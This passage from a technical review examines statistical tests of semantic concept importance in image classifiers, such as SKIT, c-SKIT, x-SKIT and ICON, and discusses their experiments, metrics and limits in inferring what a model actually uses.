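| Setting | True null hypothesis | Test |
|---|---|---|
| β₂ = 0 | Y ⊥ Z₂ | SKIT |
| β₁ = 0 | Y ⊥ Z₁ given Z₂ and Z₃ | c-SKIT |
| The input has z₃ = 0 | Given z₃, adding z₂ leaves the output's distribution unchanged | x-SKIT |

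Teneggi and Sulam ran each test 100 times at a significance level of 0.05, with up to 1,000 samples per run. With the RBF kernel, all three tests kept the false rejection rate at or below 0.05, and they rejected faster when the tested quantity was further from zero.

In the second setting, a concept can be globally important without being globally conditionally important. When β₁ = β₂ = 0 and β₃ = 1, the output rises with Z₃ and Z₁ is not in the formula. Z₁ is still globally important because its correlation with Z₃ is 0.71, but it adds nothing once we know Z₃. The experiment shows that each test works on its own null hypothesis, but it doesn't show the two tests giving different answers about the same concept, because Teneggi and Sulam ran only c-SKIT in this setting.

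In the third setting, the effect of Z₂ depends on Z₃. Suppose β₂ is positive and the input has z₂ = 1. If z₃ = 0.5, the product Z₂Z₃ averages −0.5 when we know only z₃ and equals 0.5 once we also know z₂, so the output tends to rise. If z₃ = −0.5, the output tends to fall instead. x-SKIT detected both kinds of shift.

SKIT did almost as well with the linear kernel as with the RBF kernel, but c-SKIT never rejected with the linear kernel. With that kernel, c-SKIT compares only the average products of the output, the score and each of the other scores. An auditor who used only the linear kernel would have concluded that Z₁ never adds anything, and could not have spotted the problem from the kernel's good performance in the global test.

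### Counting coloured digits

The second data set consists of the coloured-digit images described earlier, each a four-by-four grid of handwritten digits. Teneggi and Sulam trained a network on 50,000 images to count every kind of digit, and its accuracy on 10,000 new images was above 99 per cent. They tested how its count of red threes depends on its counts of the other digits. If the network counts correctly, the right answers follow from how the images were generated.

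| Digit | Globally important for red threes? | Important given all the other digits? |
|---|---|---|
| Orange threes | Yes | Yes |
| Green fives | Yes | Yes |
| Blue zeros | Yes | No |
| Blue twos, purple sevens | No | No |

In this experiment, the two tests gave different results for one concept, blue zeros. SKIT consistently ranked blue zeros above blue twos and purple sevens, which came last. c-SKIT with the RBF kernel rejected the null hypothesis for blue zeros no more often than the 5 per cent level allows. With the linear kernel, c-SKIT rarely rejected the null hypothesis for any digit.

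The conditional test needed more data than the global test. Teneggi and Sulam repeated both tests with 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 images. The global ranking stayed much the same, but with 100 images the conditional test ranked blue twos, which don't influence red threes, above green fives, which do. A likely reason is that few of the conditional tests could reject the null hypothesis with so little data, so a handful of chance rejections determined the order.

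In the local tests, x-SKIT ran for up to 400 rounds on images with zero, one or two orange threes. It rejected the null hypothesis for green fives almost every time when the image contained orange threes, and its rejection rate stayed within the 5 per cent level when the image contained none.

Teneggi and Sulam compared these results with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to an output. It highlighted only the red threes. They regard this as a limitation, because a user would not learn that the count is related to green fives. But a network can count red threes by looking at red threes alone. Green fives are important in this experiment because they help predict how many red threes an image contains, so they would be important for any accurate counter.

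In both synthetic experiments, the tests could also draw from the exact conditional distributions. In the first, for example, Z₁ given Z₃ is normal with mean (Z₃ + 1)/2 and variance 1/2. Teneggi and Sulam had to estimate these distributions for photographs, and the synthetic results do not show how well the tests control errors when the distributions are estimated.

### Attributes of animals

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) contains 37,322 photographs of 50 species and records which of 85 attributes each species has. Teneggi and Sulam chose the ten species that their models classified best. For each species, they tested the ten most frequent attributes and ten chosen at random from those the species lacks. The attributes tested for "tiger" include "stripes", "stalker" and "old world", which are present, and "tusks", "flippers" and "plankton", which are absent.

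The image experiments tested eight vision-language models: three versions of CLIP, two of OpenClip, and one each of FLAVA, ALIGN and BLIP. To classify an image, each model compares the image's embedding with the embedding of a phrase such as "A photo of a tiger". The classifier is therefore linear, so only the synthetic experiments tested the methods on nonlinear models.

Most attributes were globally important. The conditional tests rejected less often and took longer, although they could use up to 800 images and the global tests only 400. Redundant attributes and low power may both contribute. The correction for testing 20 attributes also widens the gap, because it lowers the required wealth as more attributes qualify, and more qualify in the global tests. For example, a wealth of 50 is enough if at least seven other attributes have already qualified, but not if only two have.

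Some of the conditional rejections may also be false, because the sampler matches the other scores only loosely. Each draw effectively relies on 2,000 training images, but AwA2 has only about 600 images per species, so c-SKIT usually has to redraw a tiger's stripe score from photographs of several species.

To compare the methods, Teneggi and Sulam marked each method's ten highest-ranked attributes as important and scored them against the annotations using F1, which combines the share of marked attributes that are present with the share of present attributes that are marked. They also measured how well the rankings agreed between models, using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top ranks and ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

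| Method | F1, AwA2 | Rank agreement, AwA2 | Rank agreement, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKIT (global) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| c-SKIT (global conditional) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Ten attributes are marked and ten are present, so the F1 score is the share of the top ten that are present. On average, the global test put 6.5 present attributes in its top ten, the conditional test 5.7 and the bottleneck model 5.3. A random ranking would average five, for a score of 0.5. The bottleneck model may have done worse than 5.3, since the scores listed for the eight models average 0.49, not 0.53.

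In *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, the conference version of the work, Teneggi and Sulam explain that they marked the top ten attributes because most attributes had rejection rates above 0.05. Marking all 20 gives an F1 score of 0.67, which is higher than any of the three averages. The score therefore measures only the order of the attributes, not whether the rejections are correct.

The conditional test's lower score does not mean it is less accurate. The near-synonyms for "tiger", such as "hunter" and "stalker", all count as present, so a correct conditional test could rank them low and score lower as a result. Under the rule of ten, the method must also mark attributes for which the test rarely rejects, and the order of these attributes may be close to random.

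The published list of attributes for "dalmatian" may also be wrong, since it is identical to the list for "elephant" and includes "tusks", "gray" and "hairless" among the present attributes. The scores are unaffected if this is only a mistake in the table, but if Teneggi and Sulam ran the tests with this list, the averages include one species out of ten that was scored against the wrong attributes.

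### Everyday objects

Imagenette contains 13,394 photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, such as "church", "parachute" and "English springer". It has no concept annotations, so Teneggi and Sulam used a program called SpLiCe, which describes an embedding as a combination of a few words. They tested the 20 words it selected for the training images, after removing any that overlapped with a class name, as "gasoline" would with "gas pump".

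The conditional tests again rejected less often than the global ones. This time the conditional rankings agreed slightly better between models (0.54 against 0.51), whereas on AwA2 the global rankings agreed better (0.50 against 0.46). These differences are small compared with the standard deviations of around 0.2, so the experiments do not show that either notion gives more consistent rankings. The bottleneck models agreed least on both data sets.

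Teneggi and Sulam suggest that the models may share a similar dependence structure. All the models are also very accurate, averaging 99.5 per cent on AwA2 and 99.0 per cent on Imagenette. Accurate classifiers give high outputs to the same photographs, so their outputs will be associated with many of the same concepts even if they recognise the animals or objects in different ways.

Higher ranks were more stable than lower ones as the number of images changed. With few images, the global ranking was more stable than the conditional one, as it was for the coloured digits.

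### Single photographs

For the local tests, Teneggi and Sulam used CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs. People had annotated each photograph for 312 attributes, such as "has orange bill". Teneggi and Sulam chose ten photographs from each of ten species. For each photograph they tested 14 attributes, seven present and seven absent, with random sets S of one, two or four other attributes. They repeated this on 20 photographs from Imagenette, where they tested ten words from SpLiCe and the four with the lowest weights in the bottleneck model.

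| Size of S | F1, CUB | Rank agreement, CUB | Importance agreement, CUB | Rank agreement, Imagenette | Importance agreement, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

Importance agreement is the share of concepts that two models both mark as important or both as unimportant. The original table for CUB prints it as "0.96%", but the value is evidently a proportion. The conference text also mislabels 0.71, the importance agreement on Imagenette for sets of size 1, as the rank agreement.

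An F1 score of 0.93 is far higher than any score on AwA2, and here a concept counted as important only if its rejection rate exceeded 0.05. But the design made a high score likely. Teneggi and Sulam used the annotations themselves as concept scores, so the tests did not depend on detecting the attributes in the photographs. They also chose the seven present attributes most distinctive of the species.

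Suppose the collection has 200 equally common species, and an attribute appears in 90 per cent of cardinal photographs but only 10 per cent of all photographs. Cardinals make up 0.5 per cent of the collection, but 4.5 per cent of the photographs with this attribute. Any classifier that recognises cardinals will therefore tend to give higher outputs when the attribute is present. If cardinals never have the attribute, but it still appears in 10 per cent of all photographs, they make up 0.56 per cent of the photographs without it, and this smaller difference is much harder to detect. An accurate classifier would tend to produce the expected results whether it relied on the bird's colour, its bill or the branch it was sitting on.

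The F1 score fell to 0.88 with four attributes in S, as Teneggi and Sulam expected. If four attributes almost identify the species, a fifth may add nothing. Failing to reject would then be correct, but it would still count as an error when scored against the annotations.

Agreement between models was higher on CUB partly because every model had the same concept scores. On Imagenette, each model computed its own scores, and Teneggi and Sulam also had to estimate the distribution of embeddings. An importance agreement of 0.71 is hard to judge without knowing how many concepts the models marked as important. Two models that each marked 83 per cent of the concepts at random would agree on about 72 per cent of all the concepts.

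### Annotations as a yardstick

Teneggi and Sulam use the annotations because they expect attributes that a species lacks to be irrelevant to the model. But such an attribute can be important because it lowers the model's output for that species, as "spots" might for "zebra". When a test correctly finds that the attribute is important, the F1 score counts the result as a mistake.

Conversely, a model may not use an attribute that is present. The AwA2 annotations describe the species, not the individual photograph, so "tail" counts as present for a squirrel whose tail is out of view. Some attributes, such as "old world" and "forager", describe where or how an animal lives and may leave no visible sign. A high F1 score therefore shows that a method tends to select attributes the animal has, not that those attributes matter to the model.

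*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar measure for a classifier that multiplies each concept's value by a weight. When concepts were ranked by this product, the top concept was present in only about 55 per cent of correctly classified images. Ranking by the value alone gave much better scores, although it ignores the classifier's weights and the paper warns that it can mislead.

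A better check uses models whose reliance on a concept is known. Rane and colleagues trained ten skin-cancer networks, inserting the synthetic microscope lens into a different percentage of the melanoma images for each, from 0 to 90 per cent. They audited all ten on the same test images with the same annotations, but the lens's correct importance differed between networks, because the first had never seen it in training. Their conditional measure, ICON, gave the lens almost no importance at the output of the first network. The lens's share of importance rose to 43 per cent as the networks relied more on it.

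Rane and colleagues could compare measures more directly on simulated images, where they found the true importance of each of 100 concepts by changing it and observing the effect on the networks. Only 15 concepts had any influence. The error of each measure was scored from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete disagreement. At the output, partial R² had the lowest error at 0.14, followed by ICON at 0.15. Partial R² is how much a concept adds to a linear prediction that already includes the others. In the layer before the output, ICON's error was 0.22 and that of partial R² was 0.39. Partial R² needed about 5,000 images to match ICON there, whereas ICON levelled off at about 250. Conditioning on other concepts can therefore bring a measure closer to what a network uses, but the amount of data needed depends on the method.

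*OCCAM* (2026) removes one concept at a time from a photograph and records how the prediction changes. This requires only the model's outputs and provides evidence about the model that annotations can't. But it would be an imperfect check on x-SKIT, because a concept such as "stick" can be locally important even if erasing it leaves the output unchanged.

### Later applications

The eight vision-language models that Teneggi and Sulam used all date from before 2025, and later studies have mostly applied other tests to other kinds of networks. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* notes that Teneggi and Sulam corrected for multiple testing only across a small set of concepts chosen in advance. CUTTIE instead searches whole layers of a DNA model.

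Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to brain scans of middle-aged and older people. One network distinguished binge drinkers from controls with 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and ICON identified sex as a shortcut. Neither study ran SKIT, c-SKIT or x-SKIT on newer vision-language models, so the 2024 rankings may not hold for them.

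## What a rejection shows about the model's use of a concept

Melanoma photographs often include a ruler beside the lesion. In the ISIC 2019 collection of skin images, Rane and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between melanoma and the presence of a ruler. Suppose an auditor uses c-SKIT to test a skin-cancer classifier on such images, and the test rejects the null hypothesis for "ruler". The auditor would like to conclude that the classifier uses the ruler, meaning that its output would change if someone removed the ruler and changed nothing else in the scene.

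The rejection itself supports a narrower claim. In the audit population, among images with the same scores on the other listed concepts, the distribution of the output varies with the ruler score. The auditor needs four premises to get from there to the conclusion:

1. The rejection is not an error.
2. The ruler score measures rulers.
3. No unlisted information in the embedding explains the dependence.
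4. The audit population is the one that matters.

### Is the rejection an error?

At a significance level of 0.05, more than 5 per cent of rejections can be wrong, because that share also depends on how many of the tested concepts matter. If auditors test 1,000 concepts, 100 of which matter, and their tests have a power of 50 per cent, they can expect 50 correct rejections and up to 45 false ones. Controlling the false discovery rate directly limits the expected share of rejections that are false.

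Repeating the audit on new images also helps rule out a rejection due to chance. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that two independent tests at level 0.05 both reject is at most 0.0025. Repetition doesn't help if the sampler is wrong, because every audit that uses it has the same error.

### Does the score measure the concept?

If the pictures used to train the "ruler" vector also showed ink marks on the skin, the ruler score would rise with both. A rejection could then be correct about the score but misleading about whether the model uses rulers. Rane and colleagues reduce this risk by using annotations of each image instead of concept vectors, but they note that these annotations often exist for only a few hundred images.

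In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how well common methods isolate a concept inside two language models. They generated sentences with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and a scientific subject, occurred together. Linear probes tracked the properties about equally well when the correlation in the training sentences was 0.5 or lower, and less well above that. The pictures used to find a good "ruler" vector should therefore include rulers on desks as well as on skin.

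The study also tested sparse autoencoders, which re-express an embedding as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Most features predicted only one concept. But when Mueller and colleagues increased the feature that best matched a concept, other concepts often changed too. They divided the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others. For one common type of autoencoder on the smaller model, this ratio averaged about 0.3, so the unintended changes typically totaled about three times the intended one. Even the most selective autoencoder averaged only 0.84.

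A score can detect a concept accurately even if adding the concept vector to an embedding changes much besides the concept. Accurate detection is enough for an independence test, but an auditor who wants to confirm the result by adding the vector and watching the output also needs a vector that changes little else.

### Could unlisted information explain the dependence?

A small example shows how a correct rejection can point to a concept that the classifier ignores. Take an embedding with four entries, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. H₁ measures rulers and H₂ measures surgical ink. Their correlation is 0.8, because doctors who mark a lesion also tend to measure it. H₃ measures hair, H₄ measures brightness, and both are independent of everything else. The user's list contains "ruler" and "hair" but not "ink", and the classifier uses only the ink:

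Ŷ = H₂

Among images with the same hair score, the average output is 0.8 times the ruler score, so "ruler" has global conditional importance. It also has global importance, and local importance for every image, whether or not S contains "hair". All three null hypotheses are false, yet changing H₁ has no effect on the output.

More data would not reveal the mistake. Compare a second classifier, which does use the ruler:

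Ŷ′ = 0.8H₁ + 0.6H₄

| | Ŷ = H₂ | Ŷ′ = 0.8H₁ + 0.6H₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Average output when the ruler score is 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Variance of the output given both listed scores | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Change in the output if H₁ alone rises by 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The output and the two listed scores have the same joint distribution for both classifiers. So no test that uses only these three numbers for each image can distinguish the classifiers, however many images it uses.

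Adding "ink" to the list solves the problem here, since the ruler adds no information once we know H₂. In practice, the ink score will contain errors. If its correlation with the ink that the classifier responds to is only 0.7, the ruler still provides some information about that ink, and the conditional null hypothesis for "ruler" remains false. The list of concepts must therefore be complete and the scores must be accurate.

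An auditor can check how much of the output's variance the listed concepts leave unexplained. A deterministic classifier's output depends only on the embedding, so the unexplained variance must come from unlisted information. In the example this is 36 per cent, which should make the auditor suspicious. But a small unexplained share doesn't rule out that the classifier relies on an unlisted concept. If rulers and ink always appeared together, the ruler score would explain the whole output of a classifier that used only ink.

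A rejection from a test that holds the true label fixed also doesn't show that the model uses the concept. A network can encode information without using it, which is why CUTTIE's two scores, activation and relevance, differ.

### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Rane and colleagues proposed ICON in 2026 to separate the concepts a network relies on from those that are merely correlated with them. The method divides the variance of a network layer among the annotated concepts and the outcome, such as the diagnosis, which it treats as another concept.

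1. Find the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of the layer's units that have the largest covariance. Subtract what each sum explains from its own set of variables and repeat, until a new pair of sums accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total squared covariance between concepts and units.
2. For each pair, rank the concepts by the size of their weights. Predict the sum of units from the concepts, adding one concept at a time in that order, and credit each concept with the variance it adds to the prediction.
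3. Add up each concept's credits over all the pairs. The credits and the unexplained share together equal 1.

The ranking in the second step determines which concept is credited when concepts overlap. Suppose a network's output correlates at 0.9 with the melanoma label and at 0.8 with a microscope lens, and the label and the lens correlate at 0.8 with each other. The two together explain 83 per cent of the output's variance, but methods differ in how they divide it between them.

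| Method | Melanoma label | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| ICON | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Partial R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Shapley R² | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Either variable could account for the same 62 per cent of the variance. ICON assigns all of it to the variable with the larger weight, partial R² assigns it to neither, and Shapley R² splits it equally. The data can't show which division is right. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this and chose their convention because it produces fewer false positives when many concepts are screened.

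The convention can also assign more importance to a proxy than to the concept the classifier uses. Suppose that, for the classifier that uses only ink, the ink it responds to has a correlation of 0.7 with the ink annotations and 0.8 with the ruler. The ruler then predicts the output better than the ink annotations do, and ICON would attribute 64 per cent of the variance to the ruler and about 9 per cent to the ink.

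In the audits of the skin-cancer network trained on images without the inserted lens, linear probes gave the lens up to 12 per cent of the total importance, whereas ICON always gave it less than 1 per cent in the last two layers. The convention helps explain ICON's low figure, because the melanoma label can absorb the variance it shares with the lens.

The comparison also depends on Rane and colleagues' assumption that the lens's true importance is zero. They reason that the network could not have learned to rely on something absent from its training images, but an unfamiliar object can still change an output, for instance by covering part of the lesion. Running the network on the same photographs with and without the lens would show whether the lens changes the output.

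The simulation described earlier is better evidence, because there Rane and colleagues knew each concept's true importance, which they defined as the share of a layer's variance that comes from varying the concept. Two layers before the output, ICON's error was 0.34 on the scale from 0 to 1, against 0.52 for the best of seven other methods. In the layer just before the output, ICON's error stayed near 0.20 when the list grew to 100 concepts, while the other methods' errors rose to between 0.40 and 0.85.

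However, the simulated concepts that influenced the images were all independent of one another. The simulation included many irrelevant concepts correlated with an influential one, which is the situation that ICON's convention suits. It did not include two correlated concepts that both influenced the network, where giving all the shared variance to one would be wrong.

ICON has no null hypothesis or guaranteed error rate, so it is not a statistical test. It also assumes that layers encode concepts linearly. Rane and colleagues recommend following it with a targeted check. After ICON had pointed to sex as a shortcut in the binge-drinking network, they trained another network on participants among whom sex and binge drinking were unrelated. Accuracy fell from 60 to 53 per cent, which is close to guessing. This suggests that most of the first network's small advantage over guessing came from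 the association with sex.

### Is the audit population the one that matters?

If nurses at a clinic placed a ruler beside half of the lesions, chosen at random, the ink classifier's output would be independent of the ruler. A test can also miss a classifier's use of the ruler, because the ruler score may hardly vary if every photograph in an audit contains a ruler of the same size.

An auditor can use this by changing the population on purpose. Rane and colleagues did so for a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan and whose average error was 2.89 years. For each of six concepts, including sex and blood pressure, they selected two groups of people with the same distribution of ages. In one group the concept kept its usual correlation with age, and in the other it had almost none. If the network used the concept as a stand-in for age, its error should be larger in the second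 group. The average difference in error was at most 0.07 years in either direction, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

They could not run this check for employment status, because the youngest age groups contained no retired people. The existing scans therefore cannot show how the network would treat a retired person of that age. To find out, a researcher would have to produce a new input.

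### Changing the concept instead of observing it

Interventional definitions of importance ask what would happen to the output if someone changed the concept. Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect in 2019, in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect*. It is the average output if every image had the concept, minus the average output if none did:

CaCE = E[Ŷ | do(C = 1)] − E[Ŷ | do(C = 0)]

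The notation do(C = 1) means putting the concept into the image, rather than selecting images that already have it. For the ink classifier, the causal concept effect of a ruler is zero if adding a ruler to a photograph changes only H₁. If the encoder represented the ruler's black lines as ink, H₂ would change too, and the model as a whole would respond to rulers even though its classifier uses only the ink entry.

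A model can use a concept whose causal concept effect is zero. For the classifier that detects mismatched shoes, changing the colour of the left shoe flips every prediction. But half of the pairs match whichever colour the left shoe has, so the average prediction is the same for both colours and the effect is zero. A global test also fails to detect that the classifier uses the left shoe's colour.

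DEPICT, which Jabbour and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes concepts by rewriting captions. Each caption lists what an image contains, such as two people and a couch. The researchers shuffle one concept among the captions, then use a diffusion model to generate a new image from each caption. If the classifier performs much worse on these images than on images generated from the original captions, the concept is important.

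The method requires that the classifier still work on generated images and that shuffling one concept leave the others unchanged. The researchers checked both conditions. Before any shuffling, the area under the ROC curve for six classifiers of indoor scenes was between 0.05 and 0.13 lower on generated images than on real ones. With chest X-rays, shuffling age, sex or body mass index also affected how well a second network could detect findings such as lung opacity. Jabbour and colleagues therefore conclude only that the models rely on these attributes directly or through correlated concepts. When an intervention changes several things at once, it is as unclear as in a test on observed data whether the model uses the concept itself or a proxy for it.

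*OCCAM* (2026) scores the concepts in one photograph at a time. A language model that accepts images lists the concepts in the photograph, a second model outlines each one, and a third fills the outlined area with plausible background. The concept's score is the resulting fall in the classifier's confidence. In an example about macaws, removing "parrot", "macaw" or "plumage" greatly reduced confidence, but removing "beak" or "eye" had little effect. According to the accompanying explanation, the classifier therefore does not mainly rely on the shape of the beak or eye.

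This inference is weaker than it looks because an outline of the macaw covers the whole bird, including its beak and eyes. Removing it removes every feature of the bird that the classifier might use, whereas removing only the beak leaves the rest. The classifier might also recognise a macaw from either its beak or its feathers. Removing one would then change the classifier's output little, even though it uses both. *OCCAM* records the area of each outline, so an auditor can at least compare concepts of similar size. Removing two concepts together would help find features that can replace each other.

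If the edited image is unrealistic, the editing itself may also change the output, as when a badly filled patch of sky lowered the probability of "airship". Generating a whole new image avoids a visible patch, but the lower performance in the DEPICT experiments shows that generated images cause other problems. Some edits can also be made in several ways. Removing a zebra's stripes requires choosing a white, black or brown coat, and the classifier may respond differently to each.

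### True to the model or true to the data?

Methods that change a concept and methods that observe it can disagree without either being wrong. Hugh Chen and colleagues described the disagreement in 2020 as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", and argued that the right choice depends on the application. Someone who was refused a loan wants to know which changes would alter the decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist may use a model to learn which genes are related to a patient's response to a drug. That explanation should be true to the data, because a gene can be informative even if the model uses a correlated gene instead.

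Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour interventions in almost all cases. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. An analyst can set an input to any value, regardless of the correlations that exist in the world.

The case against interventions is that they can distinguish between models whose outputs never differ in practice. If rulers and ink always appear together, so that H₁ = H₂, then the functions H₁, H₂ and (H₁ + H₂)/2 give the same output for every real photograph. Under an interventional method, the first model uses only the ruler, the second only the ink and the third both. Someone who cares only about predictions for this population doesn't need to know which of these functions the model computes. The difference matters when the model is used in a clinic that has rulers but no ink.

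This possibility of a new population is a good reason to prefer interventions when auditing what a model uses. But the argument is weaker for concepts than for numerical inputs such as income, which an analyst can set to any value. A classifier has no input called "ruler", so the analyst has to choose which pixels to change, or which direction in the embedding, and the answer depends on that choice.

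Teneggi and Sulam's three definitions are all true to the data. Their tests provide evidence about which concepts carry information about the output, and an auditor can use this evidence to decide which concepts are worth editing. A failure to reject does not rule a concept out, because the classifier may still use it.

### When the test does not reject

The concept-erasure experiment described earlier shows that a non-rejection may mean only that the test had too little power. The concept was race, inferred from the dialect of tweets, and the number of rejections rose from 0 to 13 out of 20 as the subsamples grew from 1,000 to 5,000 tweets. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports a similar rise, from 0 to 10, on a second data set. The representations were the same at every sample size, so the additional rejections came from the test's greater power.

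Even 20 non-rejections out of 20 are weak evidence of independence, because a test with 14 per cent power at 1,000 tweets would still have a 5 per cent chance of no rejections in 20 independent subsamples. On the first data set, another method did find remaining information about race. A classifier that compares each tweet with its nearest neighbours predicted race correctly for 57 per cent of tweets, compared with 50 per cent for always guessing the same group.

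This experiment tested the representation rather than a classifier's output. But an output computed only from the modified representation cannot contain more information about race than the representation does. It will usually contain less, which makes a weak dependence even harder to detect.

An auditor who fails to reject should report how large a dependence the data can rule out. For example, if the correlation between output and concept is zero in a sample of 1,000 images, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.06, so any linear association is probably weaker than 0.06 in either direction. Dependences that correlation misses, such as the dog classifier's dependence on "outdoors", need a different measure with its own margin of error.

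Proof of independence would also not settle whether the model uses the concept. A concept can be conditionally unimportant because another concept duplicates it, or globally unimportant because effects cancel out, even if changing the concept would change the output.

### A significant effect can be tiny

Rane and colleagues computed ICON scores for the brain-age network and also ran a conditional independence test on it. For each of eight concepts, they used the generalised covariance measure to test whether the predicted age was independent of the concept given the person's true age and the other seven concepts. They repeated the test for five trained versions of the network on 3,738 people, and counted a concept as significant only if the largest of its five p-values was below 0.00625 (0.05/8). The table shows the results for six of the eight concepts.

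| Concept | Share of the output's variance (ICON) | Largest p-value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the scan | 0.4% | Below 0.001 | Yes |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | Below 0.001 | Yes |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.1% | Below 0.001 | Yes |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1% | 0.0065 | No |
| Household income | 0.0% | 0.011 | No |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.15 | No |

True age accounted for about 77 per cent of the variance. The scan date accounted for less than a hundredth as much, yet the test decisively rejected the null hypothesis for scan date. One reason is that the test removes what age and the other concepts explain before it looks for an association. A concept that explains 0.4 per cent of the total variance explains almost 2 per cent of the 23 per cent not explained by age, and thousands of scans are enough to detect an association of that size.

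The verdicts for reaction time and blood pressure differ, although their shares are the same to one decimal place. The p-value for blood pressure missed the threshold by 0.00025, and a slightly larger sample could easily have changed the result. The evidence that the network treats the two concepts differently is slight, which someone who read only the last column would miss.

Variance shares are still hard to translate into consequences. A doctor would learn more from how many years the scan date shifts the predicted age, and a hospital from how many patients' treatment changes. If spiculation raises a malignancy score by 0.002 and the hospital calls back everyone with a score above 0.3, then however small the p-value is, the effect changes the decision only for patients whose scores are within 0.002 of the threshold.

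An average can hide large effects on a few people. A concept that raises scores by 0.01 on average could raise every patient's score by 0.01, or it could raise the scores of 2 per cent of patients by 0.5 and leave the rest unchanged. In the second case, if the threshold for calling patients back is 0.3, a patient who would otherwise score 0.05 could be called back because of that one concept. An auditor who reports only the average would describe both cases in the same way.
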